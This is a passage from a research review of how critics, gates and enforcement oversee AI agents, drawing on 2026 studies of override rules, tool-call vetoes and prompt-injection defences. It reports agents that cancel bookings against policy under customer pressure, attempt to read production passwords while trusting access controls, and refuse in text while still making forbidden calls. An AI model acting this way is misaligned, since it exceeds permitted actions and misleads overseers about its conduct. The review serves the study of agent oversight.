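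Agents are often in this more restrictive position because they need the result of one tool call before they can choose the next. Ray applies the argument to an agent that must follow every payment with a confirmation. A gate cannot retract an irreversible payment if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm it. An override can supply some missing actions, but it cannot consent on the customer's behalf.

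In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an agent carried out the steps of a project as a user requested them, and a gate blocked steps that were already done, cancelled or not yet permitted. With the gate in place, there were still 68 omissions (required steps that the agent did not validly complete) across ten test configurations with one model. In 17 cases the agent declined a step that the software had told it to perform, and in 16 it submitted the wrong code or order number. The other 35 were false blocks, caused by errors in the gate's record of the task.

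Advice can address some omissions by reminding the agent of an action it still has to take. Another approach is to check the plan before the agent starts. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a plan in a restricted programming language, and a theorem prover then checks every path through it. The prover can reject a plan that omits a required future action or can get stuck. During the task, a gate blocks forbidden calls, and the plan shows the agent what it can do instead. On 207 tasks with four models, the system broke none of the formalized rules and raised task success by 5 to 44 percentage points over the best alternative. The agent can still depart from the plan or stop early, so the system makes the right action more likely but can't guarantee it.

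## What changes when the same review is given more authority?

Most comparisons of critics with different levels of authority also change something else. The critic gets a different prompt, or the working agent reads the review and writes something new, so the wording of the review may matter as much as the critic's authority. Ali avoids this problem by collecting one review of each proposal and working out what the final decision would be under two authority rules, so any difference between the two decisions comes from the rule.

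### The task and the two rules

In the main test, seven imaginary parties each want a policy close to their own preferred position, and some preferences carry more weight than others. The working agent must choose one of seven policies, and it has two duties in strict order. The policy must lie within a set distance of what one protected party wants. Among the policies that meet this constraint, the agent must pick the one with the smallest total weighted distance from all seven parties. In symbols, the right answer is

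a* = arg min L(a), over the options with g(a) = 1

where g(a) is 1 if option *a* meets the constraint and L(a) is its total distance. Ali generated 96 such tasks, each with a single right answer that a program can compute.

A proposal can be in one of three states:

- *C*, correct: it is the best permitted option.
- *V*, violating: it breaks the protected constraint.
- *U*, compliant but not best: it meets the constraint, but another permitted option has a smaller total distance.

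Ali planted one proposal of each kind in every task, which gave 288 reviews per model. The critic ran on one of two open models, Qwen3-8B or Mistral-Small-24B. It received the task and the proposal, then filled in a form with the proposal's constraint value, its judgement of whether the proposal broke the constraint, a recommended option and that option's constraint value. The critic could recommend the option already proposed.

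Under broad override, the recommendation becomes the final decision whenever the software can parse the form. Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the form correctly shows that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the recommended option meets it. A program checks the entries against the task data. Suppose the maximum distance is 10 and the proposal lies at 12. If the critic recommends an option at 8 and records both distances correctly, the recommendation replaces the proposal. If the critic miscopies the 12 as 11, the proposal stands, even though the recommendation was sound. If the proposal lies at 7, it meets the constraint, so the critic cannot replace it.

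### Splitting the effect by state

For each state *s*, Ali defines the effect of the gate as the difference it makes to the chance of ending with the best option:

δ_s = P(best option | gate, s) − P(best option | override, s)

If π_C, π_V and π_U are the shares of proposals in each state, the overall effect is

Δ = π_C δ_C + π_V δ_V + π_U δ_U

The rules constrain all three signs before anyone runs a model. The gate never changes a correct proposal, whereas override might, so δ_C cannot be negative. The gate also never changes a compliant proposal that could be better, whereas override might improve it, so δ_U cannot be positive. When a proposal violates the constraint, the gate either makes the same switch as override or leaves a wrong answer in place, so δ_V cannot be positive. The experiment measures the size of each effect, which depends on how the critics behave.

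### The measured effects

Ali repeated the test on a second kind of task, in which the agent chooses one of seven portfolios of public projects. A portfolio must stay within a budget and reach a minimum coverage of a protected group. The best portfolio is the one with the greatest public benefit among those that meet both requirements. The table gives δ for each state in percentage points, and each figure is based on 96 proposals.

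| Task | Model | Correct | Violating | Compliant but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial policy | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Spatial policy | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

On the spatial tasks, broad override spoiled 85 of 96 correct proposals with each model, and the gate spoiled none. The gate blocked few improvements on these tasks, because override changed only two compliant proposals to the best option with Qwen and six with Mistral. The portfolio critics were much better at finding the best option. With Mistral, override changed 84 of 96 compliant portfolios to the best one, and the gate blocked all 84 of these changes.

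The better rule therefore depends on what the working agent tends to propose. Leaving violations aside, the gate does better when the share of correct proposals exceeds |δ_U| / (δ_C + |δ_U|). This threshold is only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral on the spatial tasks, but 46% and 68% on portfolios. The general comparison of harms depends on base rates in the same way, but here missed improvements count as an additional harm. The choice is easier if breaking the constraint matters far more than missing the best option, because the gate raised the share of final decisions that met the constraints in all four combinations of task and model, by between 1.0 and 28.5 points when averaged over the three states.

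The planted proposals came in equal numbers, which no real agent would produce. So Ali also had each model make its own proposals on the 96 spatial tasks and had a separate call of the same model review them.

| | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals: correct / violating / compliant but not best | 8 / 14 / 74 | 4 / 3 / 89 |
| Best option chosen, no review | 8 | 4 |
| Best option chosen, broad override | 3 | 6 |
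| Best option chosen, evidence gate | 9 | 4 |

Override with Qwen fixed two answers and spoiled seven, while the gate fixed one and spoiled none. With Mistral, override fixed six and spoiled four, and the gate changed no outcome. The decomposition, which combines the models' own mix of proposals with the effects from the planted ones, predicts a gate-minus-override difference of +5.8 points for Qwen and −2.1 for Mistral, close to the observed +6.3 and −2.1. Both sets of figures come from the same tasks, so their agreement is more a check of consistency than a test on new tasks. The Mistral difference is also well within the range of chance, and even the best arrangement answered only 9 of 96 tasks correctly.

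The models' own proposals suggest why the critics did so much damage. When a model chose a compliant but inferior option, it was nearly always the one closest to the protected party (68 of 74 cases for Qwen and 88 of 89 for Mistral). The models treated the first duty as the whole task, and they probably made the same mistake as critics. In an earlier, simpler test, Ali set the constraint so that only one option met it, which made the second duty irrelevant. Override then spoiled only eight of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and five with Mistral, which supports this reading.

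### Letting the critic leave the proposal alone

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the critics to change something. Ali tested this by adding a field that made the critic choose whether to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate the case because it could not verify the comparison. Under override, only an explicit "replace" took effect. The two models reviewed new copies of 48 of the spatial tasks in all three states.

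| Outcome under override, of 48 | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 | 48 |
| Violations changed to a permitted option | 27 | 47 |
| Compliant proposals improved to the best option | 0 | 30 |
| Compliant proposals turned into violations | 0 | 5 |

Qwen kept every correct proposal, but it also kept every compliant proposal that it could have improved and 19 of the 48 violations. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals. It can't have done so only because it was unable to find the right answer, since the tasks were the same for each kind of proposal. On 30 of them, Mistral picked the best option when a different one was proposed but replaced that same option when it was the proposal.

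Adding the evidence gate to this form made no difference with Qwen. With Mistral, the gate saved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also lost the 30 improvements. A designer who had tested the form only with Qwen might have concluded that the gate was unnecessary.

Neither model ever chose to escalate, though other critics use such an option heavily. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) gave a critic of agents' planned steps a "defer" verdict for cases it could not settle. If every deferral had blocked the work, the critic would have stalled 61% of the faultless eight-step stretches but only 38% of the faulty ones.

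### How far the result carries

Both models are small by current standards, and Ali ran them in compressed form on a single desktop computer. The tasks are synthetic tables with seven options and a computable answer. They suit the evidence gate unusually well because a program can confirm every violation. A gate like this could check the 24-hour rule for airline cancellations, but not whether a report is persuasive.

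Formatting can also distort comparisons of this type. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) recorded one revision of each answer and replayed it under rules that adopted it never, always or only when the model's confidence in its first answer was low. Where unreadable answers were common, changes in whether the software could read an answer affected accuracy more than changes in the answer itself. Ali's main results are fairly safe from this problem because an unreadable review leaves the proposal in place under both rules. Formatting may, however, account for some of the drop in repairs in one side test. When Ali added a field for the recommended option's total distance, 38 of Mistral's 288 reviews became unparseable, and the share of violations it repaired fell from 100% to 85%.

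The larger gap is that the experiment doesn't test a critic that can only advise or one that can only veto. A fixed review determines the outcome when the critic can override the working agent, but it isn't enough to test advice or a veto, because the agent then has to produce a new response. The override result shows what advice would do if the agent always followed it, but real agents can often fail to do so. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematics agent changed its answer after only 34% of the useful non-binding criticisms.

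A veto that required the same evidence as Ali's gate would protect correct proposals just as well, because it would never block them, but it could not supply the repairs.

### Other tests on fixed work

A few other studies also change what a review can do while keeping the work, or even the review, the same. The cleanest, though very small, is *Question-Aware Evidence Ledgers for Video Relational Reasoning* (2026). Ou, Qi and Ma generated one pool of suggested corrections to GPT-5.5's answers on 200 questions about videos and varied only the rule for accepting them. Accepting a correction whenever two reviews agreed on it fixed two answers and broke four. Also requiring specific supporting evidence fixed the same two and broke none. Adding a third confirming source instead of the evidence requirement fixed one and broke four. The results point in the same direction as Ali's, with a much stronger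 model, but the researchers used these same questions to design their rules.

*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a veto with advice. The system extracts figures from reports of clinical trials, and a critic rereads the cited page to see whether it arrives at the same value. In one version, any value the critic could not reproduce was kept out of the table. In the other, the critic's reading went to an agent that made the final decision. The veto often removed correct values because the critic failed to find a number that was there, and 53% of the values lost to it had been correct. Advice did better by only about one cell in a thousand, correcting 0.38% of all cells compared with 0.26% for the veto. Both versions spoiled 0.34%.

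On customer-service work, a veto looks more useful. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, had a critic review finished τ²-bench retail conversations, so its verdicts could not affect the agent's behavior. The critic saw at most the last eight messages and had no access to the database. It rejected 83 of 137 failed episodes and 16 of 92 correct ones. Letting the critic withhold the results it rejected would do more good than harm unless withholding a correct result were more than about five times as harmful as accepting a bad one. But withholding a result would not reverse a mistaken refund.

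The damage that extra authority can do depends heavily on the critic. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, sent the same 100 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems to several critics. A rejection obliged the working agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to try again, but the agent could return the same answer. When the critic was the same model, it rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. The agent kept 15 of them, and the three it changed all became wrong. Accuracy ended at 58%, compared with 52% without review. If the agent had given up all 18, accuracy would have been 43%. Even fixing every wrong answer that it had left unchanged after a rejection would then only have brought accuracy back to 52%. A critic from another model family, gpt-oss-20b, rejected only one correct answer and raised accuracy to 64%. With that critic, the agent could have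 lost at most one more correct answer by obeying every rejection.

In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested Ali's two models and Qwen3-14B on more realistic material, questions about company filings. Each model checked and revised its own draft, and the revision became the final answer. These reviews recovered 8.1% of the facts that the drafts had missed or misstated and damaged 6.7% of those the drafts had right. They were far less destructive than override was on Ali's spatial tasks. On FinQA, a set of calculation questions, the check still lowered accuracy for all three models by about half a point.

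Much as Vasudev and colleagues weigh rescued tasks against spoiled ones, Guo and colleagues find what share of the facts a draft must miss or misstate before revision repairs more facts than it damages. With their own more targeted repair method, this threshold was 40% on one benchmark and 54% on FinQA. Repairing only the drafts that a predictor placed above the threshold raised the share of correct facts by 0.8 to 1.5 points compared with repairing every draft. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), such corrections broke slightly more of frontier models' answers than they fixed on questions about physical constants, where nearly every answer was already right.

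Newer models may also rarely use a power to override. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated conference peer review with eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent read a paper and its reviews and recommended a decision, and a second agent with the same material was free to decide otherwise. When a majority of vague reviews argued against the paper's real outcome, the second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases, although 457 of the final decisions followed that majority against the real outcome. When explicitly told to override recommendations that merely counted votes, the second agent still agreed in 891 of 939 cases. The real outcome is an imperfect standard for the right decision, but these agents overrode far less often than Mistral, which made 48 replacements out of 48.

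*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) includes the advice-only arm that Ali's study lacks. Teams of agents wrote reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager that could only comment and once with a manager that could reject work and force up to two revisions. A panel of models rated the usefulness of the reports at 4.72 out of 5 in the advice-only arm and 4.62 in the other, which also used about 50% more tokens. The first drafts were indistinguishable in length, vocabulary and use of hedging words such as "may" and "could", but the forced revisions kept most of the text and added hedges. Two human raters showed no clear preference, choosing the advice-only report in 21 of 39 decided comparisons. The managers also wrote different reviews in the two arms, and the advice-only teams never revised, so the slightly lower usefulness rating may come from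 the revisions rather than from the manager's authority.

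## Is it enough to warn the agent, or must the rule be enforced?

An experiment to isolate the value of a veto should give the working agent the same verdict once as advice and once as an enforced rule. Zhang and colleagues come close to this by keeping the task rules, model and test episodes fixed and varying only how strongly software pressed the rules on the agent. Most of the benefit came from telling the agent plainly what to do when it mattered. Enforcement added a lot for a small model that often ignored instructions, but much less for models that usually followed them.

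### The same rules at four strengths

In each episode, a user gives the agent a project plan, such as one for buying equipment, and then requests its steps out of order over 44 turns. Partway through, the user cancels one step and changes some prerequisites. Each request carries a new work-order number. The agent performs a step by writing a line that combines this number with the step's code, so a program can check exactly what the agent did. An episode is a strict success only if the agent performs each requested open step exactly once, performs no blocked, cancelled or unrequested step, and repeats a finished step when the user explicitly orders a redo.

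The rules reach the agent in one of four ways:

- **Transcript:** the agent sees only the plan and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** software adds an accurate list of every step's status to each message.
- **Directive:** software works out which step the user means and adds one instruction, for example that the step is already done and the agent should not redo it.
- **Enforcement:** the agent receives the same directive, and software also refuses any booking that breaks the rules.

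Because the enforcement version includes the directive, the difference between the two shows what a veto adds to advice.

The critic here is a state machine, ordinary code that tracks whether each step is open, blocked, done or cancelled. A language model turns the plan into a graph of steps and matches each request to a step, and the code then works out the verdict. With the standard wording of requests, the model matched at least 99.7% of them correctly. The main results therefore show how much the power to block helps when the critic is almost always right. They are weaker evidence about a language model critic that reads a draft and gives an opinion.

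One turn shows how the versions differ. The agent obtains an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user rewords the request for delivery insurance and gives a new work-order number, but doesn't ask the agent to redo the step. In such cases, the plan requires the agent to confirm that the step is done and book nothing. With only the transcript, the agent books the step again. With the checklist, it notes that the step is "already marked DONE" but still books it again. With the directive, it cites the earlier work order and stops. It does much the same in the enforcement version, so there is no booking for the gate to block.

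To find out why the checklist failed, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such turns with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, running without reasoning. It repeated the finished step in 21% of replies when it had only the transcript, 10% when it also had the checklist and 1% when it had the directive. In most of the repeats, the agent checked that the step's prerequisites were complete but not whether the step still needed doing. It relied heavily on its own earlier booking line, and the repeat rate rose to 79% when the researchers erased that reply. This may also explain why agents did better with a status list they wrote themselves than with the accurate checklist (70% strict success against 55%), although nobody verified their lists.

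The table gives strict success on ten-step plans, with 128 episodes behind each figure.

| Version | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Qwen3-235B's success with the transcript alone more than doubled when it reasoned before each reply, and no difference between neighbouring rows was then statistically significant. On 15-step plans with more prerequisites, the checklist still raised the reasoning model's success from 63% to 88%. Enforcement did no better than the directive on these plans (93% versus 95%).

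A capable model may need neither a warning nor a gate if the rule is clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes with reasoning and the transcript alone when the plan did not mention that each step happens only once. It succeeded in all 32 after the researchers added this to the plan. The sample is small, but the result suggests checking whether the instructions state the rule before building a critic to enforce it.

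Part of enforcement's lead also depends on the scoring. Agents sometimes quote a step's code and work-order number while declining it. The strict score counts this as a booking, while a more lenient score counts it as a refusal. On the lenient score, Qwen3-235B without reasoning reaches 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%, and the gap between directive and enforcement is no longer significant. The gap stays wide for the smaller model, at 77% against 97% on 15-step plans. The lenient score is fairer to the agent's judgement, but the strict score better describes a system whose software acts on any booking line it finds.

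Real tool calls avoid this ambiguity. Each version was tested in 50 episodes where the agents called tools instead of writing booking lines. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 96% with the directive and 98% with enforcement, and the gate never refused a call. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 88% with either version. In some of its failures, the agent was asked for a step whose prerequisites were incomplete, completed the prerequisites without being asked, and then took the step. The gate allowed this because each call was permitted when the agent made it. A stricter gate that also refused unrequested steps raised success to 96%, but 50 episodes are too few to establish that gain.

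### How often do agents obey?

Zhang and colleagues counted how often agents obeyed directives not to perform a step, using plans that omitted the once-only rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro obeyed all 358. On 15-step plans, Qwen3-235B obeyed 94.8% without reasoning and 97.0% with it, and Qwen3.6-35B obeyed 85.4%. The smaller model did worst on directives about finished steps, obeying only 72.6%. Occasional disobedience adds up over an episode, and without reasoning, Qwen3-235B disobeyed at least once in 17% of episodes, while Qwen3.6-35B did so in 29%.

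The heed rate can overstate obedience because a directive arrives before the agent has proposed anything, so the count includes turns on which the agent would have done the right thing anyway. The replayed turns allow a rough correction. For Qwen3-235B, the directive cut repeated steps from 21% to 1%, preventing about 95% of the errors. For Qwen3.6-35B, it cut them from 47% to 34%, preventing only about 28%. That low figure probably reflects the text format as much as disobedience. In more than half of the smaller model's repeats, its output first stated that the step was done and then included a booking line anyway. When the model had to call a tool, it repeated finished steps only 2% of the time, even without a directive.

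The placement of the advice also affects how well it works. When the researchers moved the same directive from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, Qwen3-235B's success rate on ten-step plans fell from 84% to 39% without enforcement and from 98% to 66% with it. On 15-step plans, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate with enforcement fell from 97% to 26%. The gate still refused forbidden steps, but agents that overlooked the directive also failed to perform required ones, so finishing the task still depended on the agent following the advice.

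When the agent learns of a refusal also matters. In the original design, it learned only at the next turn that the gate had rejected a booking, so 70 of 86 rejected bookings by Qwen3.6-35B looked to the user like completed work. When the gate notified the agent within the same turn, before it wrote its reply, rejected bookings no longer looked completed, and strict success barely changed.

### The airline test

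Zhang and colleagues also tried the approach on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. A model turned the policy document into 16 rules, and ordinary code compared each proposed change with those rules and the current database. Qwen3-235B without reasoning played both the agent and the customer, with two attempts at each of 50 tasks.

In one version, the software displayed the relevant facts after each lookup, such as the age of a booking and whether it had insurance, and listed the changes the rules already prohibited. In another, it blocked a forbidden change once, then notified the agent of the reason and that the change would go through if the agent issued the identical call again. With enforcement, the software refused the change every time.

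| Version | pass^1 | Gain over no critic (95% interval) | Forbidden changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 39% | – | 26 |
| Record shown | 52% | +13 points (1 to 25) | 4 |
| Notice that the agent may override | 49% | +10 points (1 to 19) | 8 |
| Enforcement | 54% | +15 points (4 to 26) | 0 |

Each version had better task success than no critic, but the three were too close to rank on that measure. They differed more clearly in the number of forbidden changes. The agent cannot restore a cancelled booking, so eight violations in 100 conversations are a strong reason to prefer the gate to the notice.

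The software sent 30 notices, and the agent heeded 22 of them, or about 73%. In the other eight cases, it repeated the call and made a change that still broke the rules. Six of these changes were cancellations of bookings that did not qualify, typically after pressure from the customer. In one case, the customer cited a colleague's verbal promise, and the agent acknowledged the policy but replied, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture". Each notice stopped the first attempt and made the agent ask again, so an ordinary comment that let the call proceed might have had less effect.

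With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, the gate made no detectable difference. Pass^1 was 73% without it and 75.5% with it. This smaller but newer model attempted a change that broke the rules in only 3.5% of conversations, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its mistakes were ones the rules did not cover, such as choosing the wrong flight or payment method in an otherwise permitted change. An agent that rarely breaks the rules gains little from enforcement, as the trade-off described earlier predicts.

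The gate's accuracy also depended partly on a good set of rules. Those rules would have blocked none of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. When the researchers had the model write another set from the same policy, using an earlier version of the rule format, it would have blocked 10 of the 49. Code applies the rules, but the model that writes them may misread the policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the rules before letting them block changes, and turning any rule that fails into a notice that the agent can override.

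### When agents may insist

A larger experiment in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) includes a similar compromise. Its rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, such as "a search must come before the final answer". Code checks each proposed tool call against the rules that a partial run can already violate. Seven models each completed 360 runs per setting, across 12 kinds of workflow with simple arithmetic tools. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that the whole run satisfies.

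In the "block and warn" setting, the software stops a forbidden call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent's next call is identical. In the "soft block" setting, the call stays blocked even if the agent repeats it, and the run ends after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
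| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning improved compliance for five models and slightly lowered it for the two that had complied best on their own. It also worked better than the soft block for six of the seven. Elkoussy and Perez report that agents rarely insisted on a blocked call, so the right to insist probably explains little of that difference. More likely, the soft block ended runs before the agents could recover, and a run that stops early also loses points for every required call it never made. How agents continue after a refusal can therefore matter more than whether the refusal is final.

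The agents rarely insisted, which is encouraging for advice but doesn't show that they accepted the warnings. An agent that changed one argument and tried again did not count as insisting, even if it was still trying to do the forbidden thing. The setting was also easier than the airline one, where a customer pleaded for exceptions. Because the researchers derived the rules from a correct solution to each task, the warnings offer little evidence about whether agents would insist when the critic is mistaken.

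### When the warning is wrong

Advice is most useful if the agent can tell mistaken warnings from correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by their critic, the agents showed little ability to do this.

In one test, a different model reworded the user's requests. It changed "Place the main equipment order" to "the major equipment acquisition", for example, which the matching model confused with another step. The matching model's accuracy fell only from 100% to about 98%, but one misdirected turn can make an episode fail. Over 64 episodes with Qwen3-235B, strict success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with enforcement. Success with the transcript or the checklist did not change significantly. The agent could interpret the reworded requests correctly without advice, but when the software reported that an unfinished step was already done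 or blocked, the agent usually skipped it.

The researchers also corrupted the state machine's own record, for example by marking unfinished steps as done. An average of 0.8 such errors per episode lowered strict success with enforcement from 98% to 72%. Most of the 22 resulting omissions came from bad advice, even though the critic could also block steps. The agent obeyed a false directive in 16 of them, and in the other six it attempted the correct step and was refused.

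A veto did more harm than advice on PM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether an agent remembers to act at the right moment. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 short scenes. In each, it must choose which of its pending tasks are due, based on an event in the scene, the time, or information it has to look up. The score, F1, is high only if most of the tasks the agent chose were due and it chose most of the due tasks. The software cannot determine which tasks are due from a record of finished steps, so a language model judged this instead.

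Zhang and colleagues built two gates for this test. The judgement gate blocked any task that the model had not identified as due. The status gate blocked only tasks recorded as finished or cancelled.

| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Judgement gate | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Status gate | 0.72 | 0.66 |

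With Qwen3.6-35B, the judgement gate did worse than no help. The model behind it identified only 37% of the due tasks, and in a typical run the gate refused about 22 choices, 17 of which were correct. The directives came from a similarly weak judge, which found 39% of the due tasks, but they did far less damage because the agent could still choose a task the judge had missed, while the gate blocked it. This is the closest the study comes to giving an unreliable model critic a veto, and the result fits the high error rates of such critics elsewhere.

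With Qwen3-235B, advice in the form of directives reduced missed tasks but increased wrong choices, and the software had recommended about 17 of the 21 wrong choices per run. The checklist worked best for this model because it reminded the agent what each task was waiting for and let it decide what to do. All these scores come from four runs of the same simulated week, so small differences may not carry over to other scenarios.

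### Preventing harm without preventing attempts

A gate can stop a forbidden action without making the agent any less likely to try it. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured the two effects separately. The study gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for reading sensitive records in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and used manipulative prompts to ask for data the models should not retrieve. In some runs the tools were unrestricted, while in others coded rules blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the results.

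Under a neutral system prompt, enforcement reduced the share of conversations in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply. The reduction was significant for all six models and ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM-4.7. The share of conversations in which the agent attempted a forbidden call changed by at most 4.5 points, with no significant change for any model. The samples may have been too small to detect a deterrent effect of less than 10 to 13 points.

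However, the gate had little chance to deter forbidden calls in this design. A model had no sign of the gate until it blocked a call, and by then the conversation already counted as containing a forbidden attempt. The result shows that an unannounced gate does not prevent first attempts, but not whether a model would make fewer attempts if it had been told about the gate or had encountered it in earlier tasks.

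Warning the models reduced how often they attempted forbidden tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira added an instruction to verify that an action was authorized and appropriate before calling any tool. The share of conversations with at least one forbidden attempt fell from 69% to 27% for GPT-5.2 and from 20% to 5% for Claude, and the other four models also improved. But DeepSeek V3.2 still attempted a forbidden call in 62% of conversations. A sensible design would therefore use the instruction to reduce attempts and the gate to block those that remain.

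An agent may also become careless if it assumes that a gate exists. In one run, Claude recognized that a prompt was trying to manipulate it and said it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The gate blocked the calls, but they would have succeeded without enforcement. One run cannot show how common this behavior is. Attempt rates were similar with and without enforcement, so there is no sign that the gate itself encouraged it.

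An agent's text is a poor guide to whether it has heeded a warning. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused the request in its text in 266 conversations but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. The model may have made some of these calls to explore before deciding to refuse. Even so, measures of how often agents heed warnings should be based on the record of tool calls, because counting written refusals would have made GPT-5.2 look far more compliant than it was.

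Training can reduce the number of bad actions an agent proposes before a critic reviews them. Elkoussy and Perez used their compliance score as a reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on simplified workflows. On the full benchmark, with no gate in place, its compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. The researchers trained only one small model, and it still failed every task in the hardest workflow. Where such training works, bad actions become rarer, which weakens the case for a veto.

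## What happens to the task after a block?

After a veto, the software can end the run or send the refusal back to the working agent so it can try again. Sending it back with reasons usually saves more legitimate work than ending the run and lets through little extra harm. The benefit depends on how specific the reasons are and whether the block was correct.

### Ending the run or returning reasons

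*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared two responses to a flagged tool call, using the same critic for both. The working agents did banking, travel and other ordinary tasks, while attackers tried to divert them with prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the text an agent reads. The critic, a 7-billion-parameter model called TS-Guard, reviewed every tool call before it ran. In one version, the guardrail system LlamaFirewall ended the run as soon as TS-Guard flagged a call. In the other, the agent received TS-Guard's analysis and could revise its action.

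On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 such jobs, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 56.16% of the time without a critic. Ending the run after a block cut this to 0.95%, but the agent completed only 20.79% of its legitimate tasks. When the critic gave the agent reasons for the block instead, attacks succeeded 1.16% of the time and the agent completed 42.78% of its tasks. The table adds a second agent and a second benchmark, ASB, which places the injection either in the user's request (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect).

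| Test and agent | Attack success: run ended | Attack success: reasons | Tasks completed: no critic | Tasks completed: run ended | Tasks completed: reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1% | 1% | 27% | 21% | 43% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 2% | 43% | 36% | 43% |
| ASB direct, GPT-4o | 6% | 7% | 13% | 3% | 19% |
| ASB direct, Qwen2.5-14B | 6% | 7% | 19% | 4% | 30% |
| ASB indirect, GPT-4o | 6% | 6% | 48% | 47% | 49% |
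| ASB indirect, Qwen2.5-14B | 7% | 7% | 52% | 50% | 58% |

On AgentDojo, GPT-4o completed more tasks when the critic gave reasons for its blocks than when there was no critic, probably because the critic steered it away from injected tasks that had been using up its steps. Its average number of steps fell from 6.4 to 3.8, although the feedback gave it 36% more text to read. Qwen2.5-14B, which had been much less vulnerable to the injections, completed no more tasks than it had without a critic.

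A wholly harmful request contains no legitimate work to save after a block. GPT-4o refused 96.59% of the 176 such requests in the AgentHarm benchmark when a flag ended the run, and 94.32% when the agent received reasons for the flag.

LlamaFirewall also screened inputs with a separate filter, PromptGuard 2, which the other version lacked. That filter may have stopped some runs by itself, so it could account for part of the lost work.

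Giving the agent the critic's reasons made a large difference. In a further test on indirect injections, Qwen2.5-14B received only TS-Guard's safety rating, without the analysis. Attack success rose from 7% to 26%, and task completion fell from 58% to 52%, the same as with no critic. Mou and colleagues note that agents sometimes fail to take in the feedback, so some of the protection depends on how the agent responds.

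Explaining a block does little to help the agent if the critic is often wrong. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with another critic, ShieldAgent, GPT-4o still received feedback but completed 25% of its AgentDojo tasks, slightly fewer than with no critic. The published scores imply that, on labelled steps from AgentDojo, ShieldAgent flagged about 54% of safe actions, compared with 7% for TS-Guard.

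### Results with newer agents

Both agents in that study are old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Alibaba has since released several generations of Qwen. Results with newer agents are more mixed. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the ToolSafe method on ASB with three later agents. It still stopped most attacks, but the agents completed few legitimate tasks. The paper's own critic can allow an action, refuse it or order an update, which tells the agent to drop the harmful part of its plan and keep the user's goal. The table shows attack success followed by legitimate tasks completed, both under indirect injections.

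| Agent | No critic | ToolSafe | Critic with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 2% | 10% / 16% | 6% / 62% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 60% / 58% | 3% / 10% | 8% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% / 36% | 5% / 10% | 6% / 81% |

Many agents gave up after ToolSafe's feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 92% of the tasks, so letting it try again achieved little more than ending the run would have. Sun and colleagues point to ToolSafe's generic hints, such as "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls", as a reason. When they put TS-Guard into their own revision loop, Gemini still completed only 13% of tasks. The agents apparently needed feedback that distinguished the injected instruction from the user's task.

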